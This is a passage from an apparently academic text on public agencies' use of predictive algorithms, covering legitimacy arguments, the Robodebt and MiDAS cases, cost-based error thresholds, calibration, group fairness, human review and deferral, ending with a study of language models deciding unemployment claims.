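The alternatives to statistical prediction also have flaws. The textbook chapter describes research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, which found that US housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. The authorities rarely explained why. To build a predictive model, they would at least have had to state what they were trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

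The summary of the 2023 draft of *Against Predictive Optimization* calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but the summary of the published version (2024) argues that it fails on its own terms. The paper's evidence doesn't prove that every such system fails, but it supports the paper's proposal about the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use a prediction against people should have to show that it has dealt with the problems the paper raises, because outsiders seldom have the data to show otherwise.

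### The case for machine decisions

In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective water pipes after residents objected to it. When people made the decisions instead, they found far fewer defective pipes in the same number of attempts. Huq uses the episode to show that preferring human decisions can lead to worse results.

He considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: greater accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society. He concludes that none supports such a right. Officials often give no reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Machine decisions also rest on reasons, which developers supply when they choose the data and the outcome to predict.

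Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Beyond the statistical calibration of scores, he also requires that the system not rely on flawed training data, that it meet the industry's usual standards, and that it respect due process, privacy and equality. He limits machine decisions to tasks with plenty of past data and a measurable outcome, and excludes questions with an ethical component. These limits rule out much of what courts do but allow many welfare and bail decisions.

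This proposal has two problems. Developers' reasons for designing a system explain why it exists, but they may not explain why it flagged the cleaner. She would also struggle to prove a breach, because she can't tell from her case alone whether the scores are sound. Huq doubts that scattered individuals can use a right to a human decision to correct an imbalance of power with the state, and the same doubt applies to the right he proposes. That right would work better as a duty that an auditor with access to all the cases could enforce.

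The American administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese argues that US law already leaves room for automated administration. Courts require agencies to give reasons, but not exhaustive ones. In his view, an agency could usually meet this standard by disclosing what the algorithm is meant to achieve, describing in general terms how it works, and showing that its results are at least as good as those of the current process. He compares this with fining a food company for storing food at too high a temperature, where the inspector has to show that the thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain the physics. The Supreme Court has also told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

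Coglianese thinks automation could make government more democratic. Thousands of officials may each interpret a law in their own way, while an algorithm needs a precisely stated goal and applies it to every case. He thinks an agency would still have to show that it had considered the main design choices and tested the system, and he worries that automated government would lack empathy.

The thermometer comparison works only for some systems. A thermometer measures the temperature of the food, which is what the rule is about, and the company can check the reading with another thermometer. A score of 40% doesn't measure whether the cleaner was overpaid, and a second model that also gives her 40% would not confirm that she was. Coglianese's argument is strong for using predictions to choose which kitchens to inspect, but much weaker for using them to find that a kitchen broke the law.

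Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also objects that good performance doesn't show what gave someone the right to set the system's goals. Abiri is mainly concerned with perceived legitimacy, but also cites research by Calo and Citron on agencies whose automated decisions left too little record for courts to review. Coglianese, whose argument is about what a careful agency could do, might answer that these agencies already break the law as he describes it.

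### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how a government can draw a false conclusion about a person from a correct average. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) calls this a pre-programmed, rules-based process; it did not use machine learning.

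Entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other 13. His average income over the whole year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the full benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, using that average implies that he was due only A$150 a fortnight. The averaging rule therefore produces a debt of A$5,850 (13 × A$450), although he owes nothing.

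The mistake was to treat an annual total as evidence of when someone had earned the money. The tax figure and the division were both correct, so a test that checked only whether the software carried out its instructions would have found no fault. The mistake did little harm to people with steady pay, but many benefit recipients have irregular work, which is often why they need benefits. The government then left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

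In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, because the average could not establish that the person owed anything. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The average might have justified asking the man about his work, since a large gap between tax records and declared income can indicate a mistake. An agency could make the same error with a risk model if it treated the score as a finding.

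### Questions before building anything

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, recommend that agencies discuss and document whether a predictive task is legitimate before they build a tool for it. They borrow the idea of validity from social science, where it concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Wang and colleagues offer a list of 27 questions for similar purposes. For a public body, the most important ones can be put more briefly:

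1. What does the statute make the decision depend on? It may be a present or past fact, such as last month's pay, a forecast, such as whether a defendant will return to court, or a judgment, such as what is best for a child.
2. Would a perfect prediction settle that question? Perfect knowledge of who will be arrested would still not show who had committed a crime. If even a perfect prediction would leave the question open, a more accurate model can't solve the problem.
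3. If the decision depends on a fact, can the agency simply find it out? An employer's payroll record is better evidence of a person's pay than any model.
4. What will the agency do with the prediction, and is there evidence that this helps? Reminding defendants of their court dates may do more good than detaining those who seem likely to miss them.
5. What relevant facts could the person provide that the system has no way to use?
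6. Which of the remaining choices has the legislature already made, and which has it left open?

The last question is easy to overlook because many of the policy decisions behind a system look technical. Someone has to decide whether suspicion is enough to stop a payment, whether a person's childhood may count against them, whether to allocate scarce help by need or by expected benefit, and which mistakes are worse. Wang and colleagues warn that when agencies buy a finished system, they often hand these decisions to its developers without noticing.

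In the cleaner's case, the agency could use a risk score to choose which claims to check, provided the law lets it select claims by risk. The score could not establish that she was overpaid, because that depends on what she earned, which her payslips can show, and what she declared. To suspend payments at a score of 40%, before anyone has looked at the payslips, the agency needs a law that allows suspension on suspicion. If the existing law requires a finding that she was overpaid, only the legislature can change that, however accurate the model is.

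## Setting an acceptable error rate

An agency that may lawfully use a risk score still has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it will accept. An auditor or court has to judge the system by how often it makes each kind of mistake over many cases, because a single wrongful suspension proves little about the system as a whole.

### 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefits agency pays 100,000 claims and overpays 2% of them. Its software catches 80% of the overpaid claims and clears 95% of the correct ones.

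| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correctly paid | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in four is right, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1 and the software wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If 20% of claims contained an overpayment, the same software would produce 16,000 right flags and 4,000 wrong ones, so four flags in five would be right.

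Overall accuracy hides all this. The software classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but an agency that flagged nobody would get 98% right.

The agency could tell a court that its software wrongly flags 5% of correctly paid people, a claimant's lawyer could reply that 75% of its flags are wrong, and both could be right. Both might also call their figure the false positive rate. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of how airlines' passenger data are screened, warns that the term "false positive" is ambiguous and leads to misunderstandings. Any stated error rate therefore needs to specify what it is a percentage of.

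### Deriving the threshold

The standard rule for choosing a threshold compares the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of doing nothing.

Let p be the probability that a claim contains an overpayment, C_FP the cost of wrongly stopping a payment, and C_FN the cost of missing an overpayment. If the agency stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping the payment is at least as good when

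(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If wrongly stopping a payment is nine times as bad as missing an overpayment, the probability of overpayment at which stopping becomes justified is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Among ten claims that each have a 90% probability of being overpaid, stopping every payment would wrong one person on average, which is as bad as missing the nine overpayments expected if all ten payments continued.

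*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this reasoning for machine learning and notes that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness, not only money. The idea is older in medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975.

The short formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on software that detects an irregular heartbeat, uses a fuller version that counts only how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the paper's threshold falls from 38% to 22%, because the expected harm from missing a case is greater.

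Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from different starting points. An agency could make this mistake by recording 500 euros as a gain when it stops an overpayment and as a loss when it misses one. It would then count the same money twice and set the threshold too low.

The right threshold also depends on what the agency does with a flag. Suppose a missed overpayment does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly stopped payment does 9. If the agency stops payments on all 6,500 flagged claims, the 4,900 false positives do 44,100 units of harm and the 400 false negatives do 400. Without the software, the agency would miss all 2,000 overpayments, which would do 2,000 units of harm. Using the software would therefore do about 22 times as much harm as not using it, even though it catches 80% of overpayments.

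Suppose instead that the agency asks everyone it flags for payslips, which reveal any overpayment, and that a needless request is a quarter as bad as a missed overpayment. The total is 1,225 plus 400, or 1,625 units, which is better than doing nothing. The threshold for this milder step is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The same score can justify a request for payslips but be far too low to justify a suspension.

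Because stakes also differ between people, Dominitz and Manski point out that the best threshold varies from person to person, while decision-makers often apply one figure to everybody. If a wrongful suspension does 900 euros of harm and a missed overpayment costs only the sum involved, the threshold is 90% for an overpayment of 100 euros and 50% for one of 900. A claimant with no savings would suffer more from the suspension, which raises the threshold.

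### Why the scores must be calibrated

Under the formula, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability. Suppose that only 60 of 100 claims with that score contain an overpayment. If the agency stops all 100 payments, 40 are stopped in error, which does 40 × 9, or 360, units of harm. Leaving them all alone does 60 units. The agency has followed the rule exactly and chosen the option that does six times as much harm. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which applies the formula to financial fraud, therefore makes good calibration a condition of using it.

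*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured how calibration affects software that acts by itself when its score is high enough and otherwise asks a person to review the item. A wrong action counted as ten reviews, which again gives a threshold of 0.9. With a well-calibrated model, the total loss from wrong actions and reviews at this threshold was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 achieved by a threshold fitted to other data from the same test. With a poorly calibrated model, the loss was 0.99, almost the same as having a person review every item.

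Very high thresholds are harder to trust. When a wrong action was weighted as heavily as 100 reviews, the threshold rose to 99%, and one model's accuracy above that threshold fell short of 99% in 29% of the random splits of the data. Errors among such high scores are so rare that a few can change the result.

Calibration also lets an agency adjust when circumstances change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that calibrated scores make clear how to move the threshold if the cost ratio or the base rate (the share of all cases that are positive) changes. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting probabilities to a new base rate. If the share of claims with an overpayment falls from 2% to 1% and nothing else changes, a claim that had a 90% probability of overpayment now has a probability of about 82%. An agency that kept its old scores would then suspend payments on claims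 whose actual probability is below its own threshold.

### Who chooses the cost ratio

Deciding that a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed overpayment, rather than three or twenty times, is a value judgment that data cannot settle. Dankloff (2021) argues in *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* that public authorities should make their analysis of errors transparent and understandable because it involves such judgments.

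Rearranging the formula shows that any threshold t implies a ratio of t / (1 − t), even if the agency has never discussed one. The agency in the earlier example suspended payments at scores above 35%, which makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is about half as bad as a missed overpayment (0.35 / 0.65). Few ministers would defend that in public, and perhaps nobody at the agency intended it. If the agency had to publish the ratio, the legislature and claimants could at least object to it.

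Stating such a ratio has precedent. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) cite the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, conviction would require a probability of guilt of about 91%. They also think that denying food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that doesn't.

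If people disagree about the ratio, an agency can show the results for several ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixed seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and reported results across them. A benefits agency could publish the expected errors at ratios of 3, 9 and 20, which correspond to thresholds of 75%, 90% and about 95%.

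Surveys can inform the choice. The study of air travel estimated that passengers would find a false positive rate of up to 12.7% justifiable. That rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU, which may be more than the present system can handle. The acceptable rate might also differ where people trust the police less. Most passengers can expect to get through a check without much trouble, so their tolerance is a poor guide to what a claimant should have to accept when her income stops.

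The agency has a reason to choose a low threshold, because recovered money appears in its budget while the harm of a wrongful suspension falls on the claimant. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American systems and argues that the decisive question is who bears the consequences of mistakes. Los Angeles County deliberately bears them in its programme to prevent homelessness. In Michigan, they fell on the people whom a system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused. Six selected cases can't show how common either arrangement is, but they show why the body that gains from a low threshold should not set it alone.

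### Mathews v. Eldridge

American constitutional law already weighs the costs of error in a rougher way. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first giving him a hearing. He could have had one later, but claimants typically waited more than a year for a final decision. The Court said that the procedure the Constitution requires depends on three things:

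- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an added safeguard would probably reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court decided that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his benefits stopped, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, the decisions rested mostly on medical reports, and hearings for everyone would be expensive. The Court also held that the rules should reflect the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An error profile is evidence of that risk.

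The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, largely because they used different denominators. Appeals reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants took further, but only 12.2% of all denials. The second rate fell to 3.3% when it excluded mistakes the agency corrected at the first and quickest stage of review. The Court treated all these figures with caution, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision was wrong when made.

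In the example of 100,000 claims, suppose the agency wrote to all 6,500 flagged people before stopping any payment, at 20 euros a letter, and half of the 4,900 who owe nothing proved it in time. The letters would prevent 2,450 wrongful suspensions for 130,000 euros, or about 53 euros each. A court applying *Mathews* would find it hard to accept that this was too expensive.

The test determines what procedure a person is due, but it does not set a cost ratio or a maximum error rate. The Court also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair. Relying on averages can also hide severe hardship in individual cases. The majority reasoned that disabled workers were likely to need the money less than people on welfare, but Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture, and that the parents and children were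 sleeping in one bed.

Caputo sees an advantage in applying *Mathews* to AI because a court that orders an agency to improve an algorithm changes every case the system handles. He also argues that AI could reduce errors where officials already err often and decide inconsistently.

### How often officials are wrong

That argument depends on the human baseline. In the United States, state agencies make the initial decisions on disability benefits, and federal rules set an accuracy standard for those decisions. The Social Security Administration targets 97% "performance accuracy", which it equates with 99% correct decisions. The two figures differ because a missing medical document counts as a performance error even if it would not have changed the result. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the minimum at 90.6%. Under the Social Security Administration's *Standards of performance*, a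 state agency that falls below the minimum can lose responsibility for the decisions.

A public body can set an acceptable error rate for people, so it would be odd to refuse to set one for software. But a quality check may accept either answer in a borderline case, so officials can score well on it and still often disagree with each other. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, reported that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another.

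If each claim has only one right answer, the rate at which officials disagree sets a lower limit on their error rate. When two officials decide the same claim differently, at least one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of claims, their average error rate is at least 10%.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* looked for such disagreement in about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. It matched each case with a similar one decided by the same magistrate and a similar one decided by a colleague. The results agreed 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases, but about 55% of the time when a colleague decided the second. Models of two magistrates' decisions gave opposite answers in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

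These figures come from cases that were similar only in their recorded facts, which left out details such as how severe an assault was. The researchers had also removed the roughly 18% of decisions that no simple model could explain. The magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of the original cases. Two people who each refused that share at random would agree about 71% of the time, which is more than the 55% that the researchers describe as close to random guessing. The 55% figure must therefore depend partly on how the researchers selected and matched cases. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence because both figures come from the same matched cases, and it suggests that the choice of magistrate mattered a great deal.

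### Why beating the baseline is not enough

If officials are this inconsistent, a lower total number of errors is a strong reason to adopt a system, and an agency that rejects it should explain why more people ought to suffer mistakes. But a lower total is not enough to make a system acceptable, because it doesn't show who suffers those mistakes.

Suppose officers working alone would wrongly stop 6,000 of the 98,000 correct payments, spread evenly, so that everyone faces a risk of about 6%. With the software, the agency wrongly stops 1,100 fewer payments, but half of the remaining 4,900 belong to the 9,800 correctly paid people with irregular hours, such as the woman who cleans offices. Their risk quadruples to 25%, while everyone else's falls below 3%.

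Software also changes how many people the agency checks. If officers have time to check only 10,000 claims, of which 9,800 are correct, and they wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones, they produce 980 false positives. Software that checks all 100,000 claims and wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 correct ones produces 4,900, so it harms five times as many people even though its error rate is half as high.

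Whether errors fall on the same people also matters. If a monthly check wrongly flags 5% of correctly paid people at random each time, 46% of them will be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. If the software makes the same mistake about the same people every month, only 5% will be wrongly flagged, but each of them will be flagged twelve times. Those people may never get a fair assessment from the software, whereas a claimant who meets a harsh officer one month may meet a better one the next.

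Michigan's fraud detection system, MiDAS, shows how bad errors at scale can become. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that no human took part in its decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. If a claimant didn't reply within ten days or chose the wrong answer on a form, MiDAS automatically found fraud, imposed penalties of up to four times the benefits received and began taking money from wages and tax refunds. According to *Technology and Public Law*, it had a 93% error rate and falsely accused more than 40,000 people. Dedyaev notes that one administrative decision was enough to switch it on, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Caputo is right that one correction reaches every case, but a mistake also spreads this way, and may do so for years before a court steps in.

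### When the measured outcome is not the legal question

MiDAS also treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct. A discrepancy alone does not establish fraud, because the claimant or employer may have made a mistake. The software could therefore have identified every discrepancy correctly and still been wrong about fraud.

The same thing can happen to the benefits agency. Suppose that only 320 of the 1,600 overpayments its software catches involved someone who deliberately hid income, and that the rest came from honest mistakes by claimants or the agency. A flag then correctly identifies an overpayment about 25% of the time but fraud only about 5% of the time, although neither the software nor its scores have changed. An agency that tests how well its system detects overpayments can't rely on the result to accuse anyone of fraud.

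Checking calibration doesn't reveal this problem, because it only compares scores with the outcome someone chose to record. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) revisits the health programme that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Its scores appeared well calibrated for costs among both Black and white patients, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

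Past decisions can also distort the recorded outcome, as intensive care did for the patients with asthma. Suppose a child protection agency has records of 100 similar families. It helped 50 of them, and 5 of those came to its attention again. It left the other 50 alone, and 20 of those did. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the risk at 25%. But the agency wants to know the risk if it does nothing, which is 40%, so the model would understate the danger to families whom help protects.

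Zhang and Coston explain that developers can correct this by training only on families who received no help. This works only if the records contain everything that affected both the earlier decisions and the outcomes, and if enough similar families went without help. Developers who use AI to write such models should ask for the correction explicitly. When Zhang and Coston gave 11 language models the task without guidance, the six they tested first never addressed the problem in child welfare, and the five newer ones addressed it in only 23% of their answers. With full instructions, nearly all answers were right.

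### Groups with different base rates

Even a well-calibrated score that predicts the right outcome usually produces unequal error rates if overpayments are more common in one group than in another. Suppose the agency scores 100 claimants with irregular hours and 100 with regular hours. Every claimant gets a score of either 80% or 20%, the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the agency flags everyone who scores 80%.

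| | Irregular hours | Regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 50 people, 40 overpaid | 20 people, 16 overpaid |
| Score of 20% | 50 people, 10 overpaid | 80 people, 16 overpaid |
| Correctly paid people flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Overpaid people missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

A score of 80% means the same thing in both groups, but a correctly paid person with irregular hours is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one with regular hours, and an overpaid person with regular hours is two and a half times as likely to be missed as one with irregular hours.

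Equal error rates cause a different problem. Suppose the software catches 80% of overpayments and clears 95% of correct claims in both groups, but 20% of one group and 2% of the other have been overpaid. By the same calculation as for the 100,000 claims, four flags in five would be right in the first group, but only about one in four in the second. An officer who treated all flags alike would be far too suspicious of the second group.

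Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in 2016. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal base rates, a score that is calibrated within each group will give the groups different average scores for positive cases, negative cases, or both.

The conflict was central to a dispute about COMPAS. According to Cofone and Strandburg, its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not. The company that made COMPAS replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, which is also a reasonable measure of fairness.

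An agency can't avoid this trade-off by choosing whichever measure makes its system look best. It needs calibrated scores to set a threshold, but people who owe nothing have a stronger interest in their chance of being wrongly flagged, so it should publish both calibration and wrongful-flag rates. It should also check whether the recorded base rates reflect actual differences or only where investigators looked. Better evidence, such as current payslips, helps more than adjusting the threshold because better predictions reduce both kinds of error.

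### A duty to explain lopsided errors

Cofone and Strandburg propose using error profiles as a warning sign that agencies and developers, whom they regard as agents of the public, may be acting on interests of their own. These interests could include saving money by settling for a worse system, or avoiding the mistakes that get them blamed. Outsiders can't observe those motives, but they can see a pattern of errors. For example, police departments that bought the crime prediction software PredPol would complain if it missed a crime, while people it wrongly flagged had no say. Between 99.4% and 99.9% of its predictions were false positives, depending on the crime.

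Under the proposal, anyone who uses an algorithm for socially important decisions would have to publish its error profile and the distribution of its decisions across groups. If one kind of error greatly outnumbers the other without an obvious reason, or if groups fare differently, the decision-maker would have to disclose more about the system unless it could justify the pattern. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the usual excuses for withholding error profiles don't apply, because the profiles reveal no trade secrets and don't help anyone cheat.

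The duty to explain is a sensible response to the conflict between fairness measures, because unequal errors can have an innocent cause. They are a reason to ask questions, not proof of discrimination. The test for lopsided errors needs more work. Cofone and Strandburg expect random errors to be symmetric, but they are symmetric only when the two kinds of case are about equally common. If software misjudged 5% of both the overpaid and the correct claims among the 100,000, it would make 100 false negatives and 4,900 false positives.

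Auditors would have a firmer standard if agencies published how much worse they consider one type of error than the other. An agency that considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed overpayment should suspend payments only when the probability of an overpayment is at least 90%. If its scores are calibrated, at least 90% of its suspensions should prove correct. If only 25% do, the agency has to explain why, because either its scores are wrong or it isn't using the ratio it published.

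Some agencies will say that they don't know their error profile. Cofone and Strandburg consider this a warning in itself, and argue that policymakers might well ban continued use of an algorithm if nobody can supply its error profile. For systems that generate text, they would accept equivalent evidence, such as an audit of whether the answers lean in one direction. An immediate ban could do harm if the officials who took over made more mistakes than the system, but an agency can't claim that they would if it has never measured either error rate.

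## Choosing which cases a person should see

An agency that has measured the errors its system and its reviewers make can work out which cases to send to a person. Human review is a poor choice when staff have too many cases to review, when they can't recognise the system's mistakes, or when their involvement does more harm than good. Hiring more reviewers solves only the first problem.

### More cases than people can read

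In the earlier example, the software checks 100,000 claims and flags 6,500. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing the flags takes 3,250 hours and reviewing every claim takes 50,000. If an officer works 150 hours a month, an agency that runs the check monthly would need about 22 officers to review the flags, or 333 to review every claim. An agency with one officer could spend only about 83 seconds on each flag.

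The number of claims could also grow greatly, because AI agents would make claiming easier. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that people can use these agents to deal with public bodies on their behalf.

### Reviewers who can't tell

With 22 officers the agency has enough time, but to correct wrong flags reliably, an officer also needs information the software hasn't used, the authority to release a payment, and a way to learn later whether he was right. Information matters most. An officer who sees only the facts behind the cleaner's score has no basis for correcting it, even if he has a whole morning for her file. With her payslips, he might settle the matter in ten minutes.

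Reviewers can also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* returns to an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get at the work they must take over when it fails. An officer who investigated claims for ten years before the software arrived may catch mistakes that a recruit who has only confirmed flags would miss. The agency could maintain this skill by having officers decide some claims without the software.

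### When a reviewer makes things worse

Suppose the reviewers clear 60% of the false flags but also 30% of the true ones. That leaves 1,960 false positives and 880 false negatives, of which the software missed 400 and the reviewers cleared 480. In the table, each less serious error counts as one unit of harm and each more serious one as nine.

| | False positives | False negatives | Harm if a false positive is nine times as bad | Harm if a false negative is nine times as bad |
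|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| System alone | 4,900 | 400 | 44,500 | 8,500 |
| System and reviewers | 1,960 | 880 | 18,520 | 9,880 |

If the agency stops the payments of everyone it flags, a false positive is the worse mistake, and the reviewers cut the harm from 44,500 units to 18,520. But the same figures could apply to a child protection hotline, where a flag leads to a visit and missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as visiting a family needlessly. There, the reviewers raise the harm from 8,500 units to 9,880. In both cases they prevent 2,940 false positives and cause 480 false negatives, so they reduce harm only if a false negative is less than about six times as bad as a false positive (2,940 / 480).

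Stopping no payments at all would do only 2,000 units of harm, far less than the 18,520 that remain after human review. The benefits agency could miss this if it looked only at the drop from 44,500. For the suspensions to do less harm than stopping no payments, reviewers who still cleared 30% of the true flags would have to clear about 97.5% of the false ones.

Green finds that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. He also finds that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable and move responsibility away from the leaders who chose those systems. He argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

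One of Green's examples is the Wisconsin COMPAS case, in which the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it has to be good enough for that purpose. He also describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion".

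Green's examples show how agencies can use a reviewer as an excuse, but they don't show how often this happens. An agency that published a table like the one above would be hard to accuse of using reviewers this way, because anyone could see what the reviewers had achieved and what harm remained.

The reviewer may also end up taking the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a failure is blamed despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

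Elish's best-known example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that look no further than the operators.

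The officer with 83 seconds per file is in a similar position. The Detroit police officers who wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match were too, to some extent. Green reports that the city's police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen to use that software.

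Reviewers can also defeat the purpose of a policy, even if the agency lets them override the system only rarely. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment services, where senior officials set the aims and local ones make the final decisions. Suppose an algorithm assigns 100 training places among 1,000 jobseekers and gives 50 of them to people returning to work after caring for relatives, as ministers intended. Local officials may change only 50 of the 1,000 decisions, or 5%. If they take places from 25 carers and give them to 25 other people, they have used all 50 changes and halved the carers' share.

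The local officials may have known something about those 25 carers that justified each change. Tschiatschek and colleagues assume that senior officials should set the aims, and recommend that reviewers learn those aims. They also suggest choosing an algorithm that would still serve the policy reasonably well even if reviewers used their overrides in the most damaging way.

### Letting the system hold back

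Deferral is a way to use reviewers only where they are most likely to help. The system decides a case when it has enough confidence or evidence and leaves the rest to reviewers. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction and describe it by its coverage, which is the share of cases the system decides, and its accuracy on those cases. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Suppose a system decides all 1,000 claims it receives and gets 880 right, or 88%. If it leaves out the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, it gets 760 of the other 800 right, or 95%. If it leaves out the 400 lowest, it gets 588 of the other 600 right, or 98%.

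But the 400 hard claims still need a decision. The system would have been right about 292 of them. If officers are right about 300, the agency gains eight correct decisions for 200 hours of work. If they can obtain payslips and are right about 380, it gains 88. The benefit of deferring claims therefore depends on how accurate officers are on those claims. They may be much less accurate than their average, because claims that are hard for software are often hard for officials too.

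The threshold rule from the previous section extends naturally to deferral. Let r be the cost of referring a claim to a person, including staff time, delay and any mistakes that remain. Referral is the best choice when r is lower than both the expected cost of leaving the payment alone, p × C_FN, and that of stopping it, (1 − p) × C_FP. That means

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

If a missed overpayment counts as a loss of 1 unit, a wrongly stopped payment as 9 and a referral as 0.2, the agency should refer claims whose probability of overpayment is between 20% and about 98%. Without the option of referral, it could justify stopping payments from 90%. Being able to refer claims at a small loss therefore raises the probability needed to stop a payment without a check.

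This rule relies on the confidence score, but a system can give an answer a high score even when the file lacks a fact needed to decide the claim. For a legal decision, the first question has to be whether the file contains enough to decide the claim, because an official who lacks a necessary fact has a duty to find it out.

### The Colorado study

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems notice missing facts in unemployment insurance claims. They worked with Colorado's labour department, which gave them its internal training guide for adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. In one case, a worker quit after the employer cut their hourly pay from $35 to $25. To decide the claim, an adjudicator has to know whether the worker objected and whether the cut was unreasonable, which depends partly on whether colleagues took the same cut.

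The researchers wrote 250 questions. They left one to four essential facts out of 56% of them, so the correct response to those was "inconclusive". The rest contained everything needed for an answer. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's document tool NotebookLM, and gave each the same statutes and guidance.

With a standard prompt, the four systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete questions correctly. They averaged 15% on the incomplete ones, ranging from 8% for Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM to 30% for GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.5 classified the worker as ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt probably contributed to these results, because it included an instruction to give a "clear determination" and didn't mention the option of waiting.

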